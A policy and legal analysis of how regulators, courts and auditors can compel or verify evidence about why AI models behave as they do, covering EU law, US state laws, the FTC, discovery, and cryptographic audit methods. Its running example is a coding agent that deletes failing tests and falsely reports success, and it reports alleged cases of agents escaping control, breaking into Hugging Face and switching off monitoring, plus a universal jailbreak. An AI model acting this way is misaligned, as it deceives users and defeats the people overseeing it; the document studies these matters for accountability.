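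National authorities will supervise many of these systems. *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only if they make a reasoned request, they need the code to assess whether the system complies, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

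An authority investigating a hiring tool that rejects older applicants would first look at the data and run tests. If the data looked balanced but the tool still rejected older people, the authority could ask for the code, and might find a rule that filtered applicants by graduation year. If the cause lay in the weights of a language model inside the tool, the code alone would not show it. Article 74 does not mention weights, but the 2026 regulation on general-purpose models lists them separately from source code.

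If an authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about a model made by another company, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, and the authority must keep what it receives confidential.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives much of the detail that the AI Act leaves out, including on outside evaluation. It is voluntary, but the Commission can take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still meet the act's requirements another way.

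The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of auditors, but a developer that offers unattractive terms could end up relying on it.

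After release, signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought of both. They also send the AI Office a report on the model. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test and, where confidentiality terms allow, outside evaluators' findings. The public sees at most a summary of this report.

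Those samples let a regulator see raw behaviour, but five are very few. If the invoice agent deletes tests in one run in 50, five random runs have only about a 10% chance of including a deletion (1 − 0.98⁵). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, which would be more useful than the five if something already looked wrong.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The public can read the safety documents that developers must publish, with legally permitted redactions, and anonymized annual summaries of the incidents.

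One kind of reportable incident concerns a motive-like property. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The invoice agent's false report would not qualify, because the agent misled a customer rather than the developer and put nobody's life at risk. Even for a serious case, the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The state would receive the developer's conclusion that the model was deceptive, but not the transcripts needed to test it.

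New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that two other Illinois bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261, would require verification that companies comply with their own safety policies, and that AVERI endorsed both. OpenAI's four pilots do not include this check. A developer whose agent deletes tests could still pass a compliance audit if the developer had run every evaluation it promised and none of them looked for deletions.

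The 2025 versions of two California bills addressed who should audit AI. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would give developers a reason to open their records without ordering them to. AB 1405, which addressed auditors' honesty more than their access, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct.

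Congress could replace many of these state duties. In April 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte said he was close to releasing a federal bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it, saying it lacked critical requirements to ensure a "race to the top" on safety. A federal law that cancelled the state duties without creating duties of its own would leave officials with less evidence than they have now.

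### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already obtain AI developers' internal documents without a new AI law. It enforces federal rules against unfair and deceptive business practices and can issue *civil investigative demands*, which are similar to subpoenas. These can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions and give sworn testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to write special reports about their business, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law.

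On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. FTC investigations are generally confidential, so the public usually learns what the agency found only if it brings a case, announces a settlement or publishes a study.

These powers are well suited to finding out what a company knew. If the invoice agent's developer had advertised it as reliable, the FTC could demand the developer's internal test results and staff messages, and question the manager who approved the release. That would include much of what OpenAI's auditors cannot see. But the FTC would be investigating whether the developer misled its customers and, like a court, could decide that without determining why the agent deleted the tests.

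State prosecutors can compel evidence too. Transformer reports that Florida sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a man used ChatGPT to plan the mass shooting he carried out at Florida State University.

### Government testers who depend on consent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have considerable technical expertise and often examine models before release. Developers give them access voluntarily, so developers decide what they can test and for how long.

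In April 2026, AISI staff spent six hours attacking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had commissioned confirmed that the launched version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

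Transformer argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the updated safeguards might well be sound. The criticism is fair, because AISI had found the original vulnerability in six hours and letting it check the fix would have been a fairly easy way to settle the matter.

Consent has one advantage over compulsion, which is that developers that trust a tester may show it unfinished models and admit to weaknesses before anyone knows enough to demand the records. With a regulator that can fine them, they may communicate more through lawyers. The AI Office seems to recognise this, since it prefers informal talks. But it can use its formal powers if the talks fail, and AISI had no such option with GPT-5.5.

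### Evidence about why a model acts

For the deleted tests, the powers would produce very different material:

| Power | What it could produce | Who would see it | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | Documentation and test results; training records if compliance depends on them | AI Office | Nothing by right |
| EU model evaluation | Reruns under changed conditions; weights and activations | AI Office and appointed experts | Nothing by right |
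| California and New York incident reports | Nothing, because the harm is too small | State offices, in more serious cases | Annual summaries |
| FTC demand | Test results, messages and testimony about what staff knew | FTC | Whatever the FTC includes in a case, settlement or study |
| UK government testing | Whatever the developer agrees to share | AISI | Whatever AISI publishes |

Of these powers, only the EU's model evaluation gives officials the right to run experiments on the model. They could rerun the task with a ban on changing tests, or search the model's activations for signs that it recognised the deletion as forbidden. The incident reports give officials the least access, since they contain only the developer's account.

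Requests for information and FTC demands fall somewhere between the two. They produce documents, but some documents are good evidence about a model. A regulator would learn far more about the agent from training logs that showed rewarded deletions than from a policy in which the developer promised to discourage reward hacking. A regulator that wants to know why a model acts as it does should therefore ask for training and test records by name, rather than rely on the documentation the law already requires.

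The records needed to explain a model's behavior may no longer exist. Annex XI of the EU AI Act asks for descriptions of training and the results of tests, but does not list raw transcripts, individual rewards or old checkpoints. A developer could delete all of these and still have all the documentation the annex requires. The AI Office could then find out that the current model deletes tests, but might never be able to determine why.

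## What courts can order disclosed

A lawsuit can oblige developers to keep raw transcripts and old checkpoints, even though the EU's AI Act does not. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. Once the case is under way, each side can use *discovery* to make the other hand over documents, answer questions under oath and open its systems to experts. Discovery can cover training records and the staff messages that OpenAI's embedded evaluators cannot read.

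### How discovery works

Suppose the software firm that used the invoice agent sues the agent's developer in a federal court. (State courts have their own rules, but the main steps are similar.)

The duty to keep evidence can begin before anyone files a claim. If the firm threatens to sue, the developer should stop automatic deletion of the agent's transcripts, the training rewards, and the messages of the staff who approved the release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records of the incident, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Their letter was not a court order, but OpenAI would find it hard to claim after receiving it that it had not expected litigation.

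Penalties for losing electronic records depend on intent. A federal judge must find that a company meant to keep the missing records from the other side before telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. If the company was merely careless, the judge can only repair the harm to the other side's case. A developer that deleted its old checkpoints before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit has usually broken no rule.

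A claimant has to write its complaint before seeing any of the developer's records, and a judge can dismiss the case if the alleged facts do not make the claim plausible. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and made all other allegations "upon information and belief". Four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026 were in a similar position. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for individual incidents. Claimants therefore depend on what journalists, whistleblowers and the companies have already revealed.

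If the case goes ahead, the firm can request documents that are relevant and not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to what is at stake. If the dispute is over a month of wrong invoices, a request for all the training data would probably fail. The firm would have a better chance if it requested graded training attempts in which the model deleted tests, and the reward each attempt received. The firm can also send written questions that the developer must answer under oath, and ask the judge to compel an answer if the developer refuses.

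Developers rarely hand over copies of their most valuable material. They put source code or data on a secured computer, usually offline, where the other side's lawyers and experts can search it under rules about notes and printing. An expert could examine a model's weights in the same way, or rerun the invoice task with a ban on changing tests. Courts have far more experience with code and documents than with experiments on models, so the firm would have to explain why it needed each experiment. The developer might also object to an expert with ties to a rival.

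In a *deposition*, lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial, normally for up to seven hours. The firm could question the manager who approved the release. It could also list topics, such as how the reward program treated deleted tests, and require the developer to prepare someone to testify about them on its behalf. A litigant can name its own witnesses, which Apollo Research could not do in its pilot at OpenAI. Testimony can also be reused. *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give authors and news organisations three executives' depositions from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

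Trade secrecy seldom lets a company withhold relevant evidence entirely in a civil case. The judge usually issues a *protective order*, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. For the most sensitive material, the order may allow access only to outside lawyers and approved experts, so the managers of a company that requested the records might never read them, even if the records decide the case.

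*Privilege* is a stronger barrier. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a related rule protects most material that a party prepares because of litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer who told the company's lawyer about the deleted tests must still answer if asked about them in a deposition.

Companies may try to extend this protection by having lawyers commission incident investigations. After a data breach, the bank Capital One had its outside lawyers hire the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia still ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, mainly because Mandiant would have done much the same work without a lawsuit. An AI developer that routinely investigates incidents would have similar difficulty keeping its findings privileged.

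Outsiders can also receive subpoenas. In its dispute with Musk, OpenAI demanded communications from Encode and The Midas Project, two nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called this intimidation, while OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). An external auditor could face a similar demand for a developer's records, and a confidentiality agreement would not by itself defeat it.

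### A defect in the model and knowledge in the company

Claimants can win some cases without proving that the developer knew about a fault. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) separates claims about design defects from claims about failure to warn, and brings each under both negligence and *strict liability*, which does not require proof of carelessness. The evidence a claimant needs depends on the claim:

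| Claim | Does the developer's knowledge matter? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design, under strict liability | Not necessarily | Transcripts, reruns, training rewards, safer designs that were available |
| Failure to warn | Yes; the risk must have been known or knowable | Tests before release, incident logs, published research |
| Negligence | Yes; it helps to show what a careful developer would have done | Staff warnings, test plans, release decisions |
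| Misleading the public, under California's unfair competition law | Not necessarily; people need only be likely to be deceived | Public promises, compared with internal results |

US product liability law mostly covers injury and damage to property, so the invoice firm would more likely rely on its contract or on the developer's promises. For those claims, a message in which an engineer wrote "it will do anything to get the tests green" might be the best document in the case, because it would show that someone had noticed the behaviour. It would be weak evidence of the cause, since the engineer might have been guessing. Training logs showing that deletions had been rewarded would be much better evidence of that.

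### Training data and chat logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. A federal court in Manhattan now handles the case together with similar suits by authors and publishers. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the main dispute as whether such training is *fair use*, a use of copyrighted work that needs no licence.

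OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on virtual machines that it controlled, rather than giving them a copy. This protected OpenAI's data but left the lawyers' work on machines that OpenAI could alter. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to trace where the publishers' articles had been used. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a change that the lawyers had asked it to make to the machine.

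In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, OpenAI denied that it had broken a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

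The chat logs had been in dispute for more than a year. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to save new chats ended that September.

The news organisations also wanted to read some of the chats. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), they first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept, then accepted its offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. It argued that the rest were irrelevant and that disclosing them would needlessly invade users' privacy.

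Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Wang found that chats without copied articles were relevant to fair use because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers competed with the original works. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying information, and the existing protective order. He also rejected a comparison with wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

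The ruling on relevance seems right, and the same reasoning would matter in a case about the invoice agent. If the agent deleted tests without mentioning it in one session in 5,000, a random sample of 20 million sessions would contain about 4,000 examples, and a search for "deleted test" could miss most of them. The privacy ruling is more debatable. A long chat about an illness or a dispute at work can identify someone even without a name, so users' privacy depends heavily on everyone obeying the protective order.

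OpenAI later used the sample in its own defence. In a brief filed on October 23, 2026, it said its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is one party's claim about disputed evidence, and the sanction the publishers seek could stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. A low rate of copying would also not show whether people use ChatGPT's answers instead of reading the articles.

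Staff messages are relevant to that second issue. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". The message is evidence of what a senior executive believed, but it does not establish how much traffic publishers lost or how the model uses their articles. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled when Hendrix wrote in November.

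### California's suit against OpenAI

California sought OpenAI's records through its own investigation before suing the company. Around October 1, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

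In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and let agents gain administrator-level access to critical internal systems.

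Most of the internal evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. It includes OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and later company research that found more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

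The 80 incidents are ones OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). They could range from a serious break-in to an agent that visited a forbidden website. The incident logs and transcripts would show what happened in each case, but California says it has not received them. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office also says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

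OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times, had not stonewalled, and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Pusateri also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In his view, the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Both accounts of the investigation may be largely accurate, since a company can hold many briefings without handing over the records that would let officials check what they were told.

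No court has ruled on the allegations. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. The state would need OpenAI's risk assessments, earlier incident reports and staff warnings to show that the attack was foreseeable.

An early accusation can repeat a company's mistake about AI agents' motives. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which attorneys general signed in August, said that the agents had meant to steal an answer key. That was OpenAI's first explanation, and METR's investigation cast doubt on it later that month.

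### Secret software in criminal cases

Criminal defendants usually have narrower discovery rights than parties to a civil lawsuit, even though they may lose their liberty. The records they need often belong to a software company that is not a party to the case.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing. The program, COMPAS, had rated Eric Loomis as likely to reoffend, and its maker treated the weighting of its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it. The court replied that he could check his answers and the public records behind it, and that the judge had not relied on the score alone. It required future reports to include a warning to judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its weighting. The court's answer to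 Loomis's objection seems inadequate, because he could not have found out whether the program gave far too much weight to a correct input.

A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder, partly on the basis of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Its maker, Cybergenetics, argued that published tests had already shown that the program worked, and offered an inspection in which the defence expert could take only handwritten notes. The court ordered the company to give defence experts the source code under a protective order, so that they could challenge the program's reliability before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results. It noted that reviewers had found faults in the code of other DNA programs. It told judges in similar cases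 to consider the reasons for a request for source code, how specific the request was, and how the court could protect the company's secrets.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. Trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a business's secrets, but a defendant wants the evidence to contest a charge. Judges can already refuse irrelevant requests and restrict how disclosed material is used. Civil courts regularly let a direct competitor's experts examine source code under such restrictions, and a defendant's expert seems unlikely to pose a greater danger. Wexler also expects companies to overuse a privilege, because a defendant who cannot see the evidence will struggle to prove that a claim of secrecy is exaggerated.

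Supporters of the privilege reply that experts will remember the code they read, even under a protective order, and that some defence experts also work for rival companies. They say companies might stop selling useful forensic tools if every case exposed their code. They also argue that published tests of a program's error rate are better evidence of its reliability than reading its code, which may run to well over 100,000 lines. In 2015 a California appeals court accepted a trade secret claim over TrueAllele's code in another murder case.

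Published tests matter because experts can read code closely and still misjudge how often a program makes mistakes. But those tests may leave out the conditions of a particular case, such as an unusually complex DNA mixture, and a defence expert with the code can look for faults that appear only under those conditions. Wexler's argument is stronger, as long as judges enforce protective orders strictly. For a language model, the defence would need the weights as well as the code.

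### Explanations and product liability in Europe

In February 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer relied on EU data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions about them.

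The court held that the company had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, how it had actually used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how a change in her data would have changed the outcome might be suitable. If the company considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much she could see. A national law could not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

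Loomis would have learned more from the kind of explanation the court described than from Wisconsin's warnings. An applicant could learn, for instance, that a higher income would have changed the decision, without seeing the formula. But the explanation would not cover why the company designed the score that way or what its staff knew about the score's errors. The right also applies only to decisions based on a person's own data, so the invoice firm could not use it to learn why the agent deleted three tests.

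Injured people will have a separate route under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm to individuals, as well as some loss of property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so neither the invoice firm nor its overcharged customers could rely on it. It could, however, cover a patient who was seriously injured because a similar agent maintaining an insulin pump's software deleted a failing safety test.

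Under Article 9, the patient would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as transcripts and test results, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court could restrict access to trade secrets and require the developer to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. The developer could also ask for relevant evidence from the patient.

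The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient may need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

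The penalty for refusing disclosure should help injured people, but a developer may decide it is better off losing one case than revealing its training records. The patient would then receive compensation without learning why the agent deleted the test. Records that the developer deleted long before the claim are no longer at its disposal, so the patient might have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty instead.

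Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there might not be able to use the new rules, because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. The rules that apply therefore depend on which country's law governs the case and when the product was placed on the market. Older products remain under the previous rules, but under the directive's preamble, an AI system counts as newly placed on the market if an update substantially changes it.

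### Why the public seldom sees the evidence

Most discovery material passes directly between the parties and never reaches the court's public file. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that a protective order issued for good cause can stop a party from publishing what it learned through discovery, as long as the party can still publish the same facts if it learns them elsewhere. In the invoice case, an expert who found that training had rewarded deletions could therefore be barred from warning the agent's next customer.

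The public has a stronger claim to documents that a party files in support of its arguments. Judges can still seal these documents or allow redactions. OpenAI's October brief about the 20 million chats, for example, has a redacted public version and a sealed full version. Judges can also unseal material later, which is how outsiders came to read Turley's message. Lawyers file the documents that help their argument, so a revealing email is more likely to appear in a public filing than thousands of training transcripts.

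Many cases also settle before trial. A settlement may require the parties to return or destroy confidential evidence and say nothing about it. The claimant gets paid sooner, and the developer avoids a public account of what went wrong. Companies can reasonably argue for secrecy during discovery, because they would fight many more requests if every document they handed over became public.

Some states limit this secrecy when other people may be in danger. Florida, one of the states suing OpenAI, forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Its law still protects trade secrets unrelated to the hazard. In the insulin pump case, a Florida court might have to release the evidence that the agent deletes safety tests but keep the developer's unrelated training methods secret.

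## Checking a claim without handing over the evidence

In the New York Times case, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data but kept the data on its own machines. Developers can do much the same for auditors, using methods that range from inspection in a locked room to mathematical proofs. The methods that protect secrets best also reveal the least to auditors, which makes them adequate for confirming a claim but awkward for finding out why a model did something.

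### Reading rooms and remote interfaces

Developers have good reason not to hand out copies of their models. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use this leak as an example of accidental exposure. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

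The simplest alternative is a *reading room*. Auditors examine the records or the model on a locked-down computer at the developer's office and leave with notes that the developer has checked for secrets. This works for a model of any size and mainly requires people's time. METR's Hugging Face investigation took six days. The auditors have to trust that the files are genuine and complete, and the developer has to trust the auditors, who will remember much of what they read.

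With a *remote interface*, auditors send prompts or analysis code, the developer's servers run them on the model, and only the results come back. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general idea as controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system, usually through the cloud, instead of giving people the software. An auditor of the invoice agent could send code that trains a classifier on the model's activations to detect whether the model has recognised a test as protected. The interface would return the classifier's accuracy, and the activations would stay on the server.

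Running such code costs little more than running the model, but someone has to build and secure the interface first. The auditor must also trust the developer to run the code on the right model and report the true result. Some information still leaks. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who recovered part of a commercial language model just by querying it.

Outsiders query the largest models through interfaces every day, but as of January 2026 external evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that existing interfaces gave too little access for much outside research, and listed the effect of deeper access on model theft as an open question. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager wrote in 2023 that there was little clarity about which interface functions researchers would find most useful.

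### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a way to run safety tests in an enclave when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

The design relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone changes a single character. An audit has four steps:

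1. The enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip then signs a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it. This is *hardware attestation*, and unlike a company attestation it does not depend on the developer's word.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the statement against the published software. The developer then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts its test code and data, so that only the enclave can read them.
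3. The enclave runs the tests and produces a single aggregated result.
4. The chip signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and the signed record goes into a public log.

The auditor of the invoice agent could load 500 secret coding tasks and publish, for example, that the agent deleted tests in 11 of them. The developer would never see the tasks, so it could not train the next version on them. Customers could also check that they were getting the audited model, because a second enclave can compare the hash of the model serving them with the hash in the log.

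Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But each extra enclave is another place where the weights or the test questions could leak, and researchers have broken into enclaves before.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) running the uncompressed model. At the paper's own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the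 cost ratio to about 5. In 2025, however, such enclaves could not span several GPUs, as the largest models require.

Developers also have their own reasons to improve the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect the company's model weights and users' data.

### Commitments to logs

A *cryptographic commitment* fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. To commit to a log, the developer hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. To *open* an entry later, the developer shows it together with the hashes that link it to the final one (about 20 for a log of a million entries). If anyone has changed the entry, the hashes won't match.

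Suppose the developer of the invoice agent commits to a million entries from its training log, and a year later an auditor asks to see 300 of them, picked at random. If somebody has overwritten 1% of the entries since the commitment, each pick has a 99% chance of being an untouched entry. The chance that all 300 are untouched is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding a changed entry. If only 0.1% of the entries have changed, the chance of missing them all is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The auditor would need to open about 3,000 entries to reduce that to 5%.

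The auditor has to choose the entries after the commitment is made. Otherwise, the developer could leave those entries alone and alter others. The calculation also assumes that the developer has not kept the original entries. If it had, it could show them when asked and use the altered log for everything else. An auditor who can hash the whole log doesn't need to sample, because a single changed entry would alter the final hash.

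A commitment shows only that a record has not changed since the developer made it. If staff left 200 rewarded deletions out of the log, all 300 entries the auditor opens will still pass. They will also pass if the logging program wrote "tests passed" for an attempt that had deleted the tests. Numbering the entries shows whether any were removed later, and comparing the log with an independent record, such as the computing power used, can expose a large omission. Frequent commitments also help, because a developer that commits every hour has to falsify its records before it knows what anyone will ask. These measures would still miss an isolated event that the developer never logged.

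Sampling is also a poor way to find something rare. Suppose the log is intact and 200 of its one million entries show a rewarded deletion. A random sample of 300 entries has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could correctly report that the log was intact and still miss its most important entries.

Commitments take very little computation, and for a training log the amount depends on the length of the log, not the size of the model. Developers can also commit to the model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies this to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Committing to all the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof for the same model took 388 seconds. But if the client does not have the model, each check reveals some of the model's weights and activations.

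### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs for test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, runs the model on a test set and generates a proof for each answer. Anyone can then check that a model with that hash gave those answers. A further proof can combine the individual proofs so that the public sees only the final score. If a customer later doubts that a reply came from the tested model, the developer can prove that it did.

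A cryptographic proof can be checked without trusting the developer's report or a chip maker, though the checker still has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof. The difficulty in 2024 was the time and storage needed to produce one. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took under three seconds. A model that writes text needs a proof for every token.

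Proving times have fallen quickly since then. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A 16,384-token run took 398 seconds, so proving 500 runs of that length would take about 55 hours. That is practical for an audit, although each proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself.

However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. They therefore suit models whose weights are already public.

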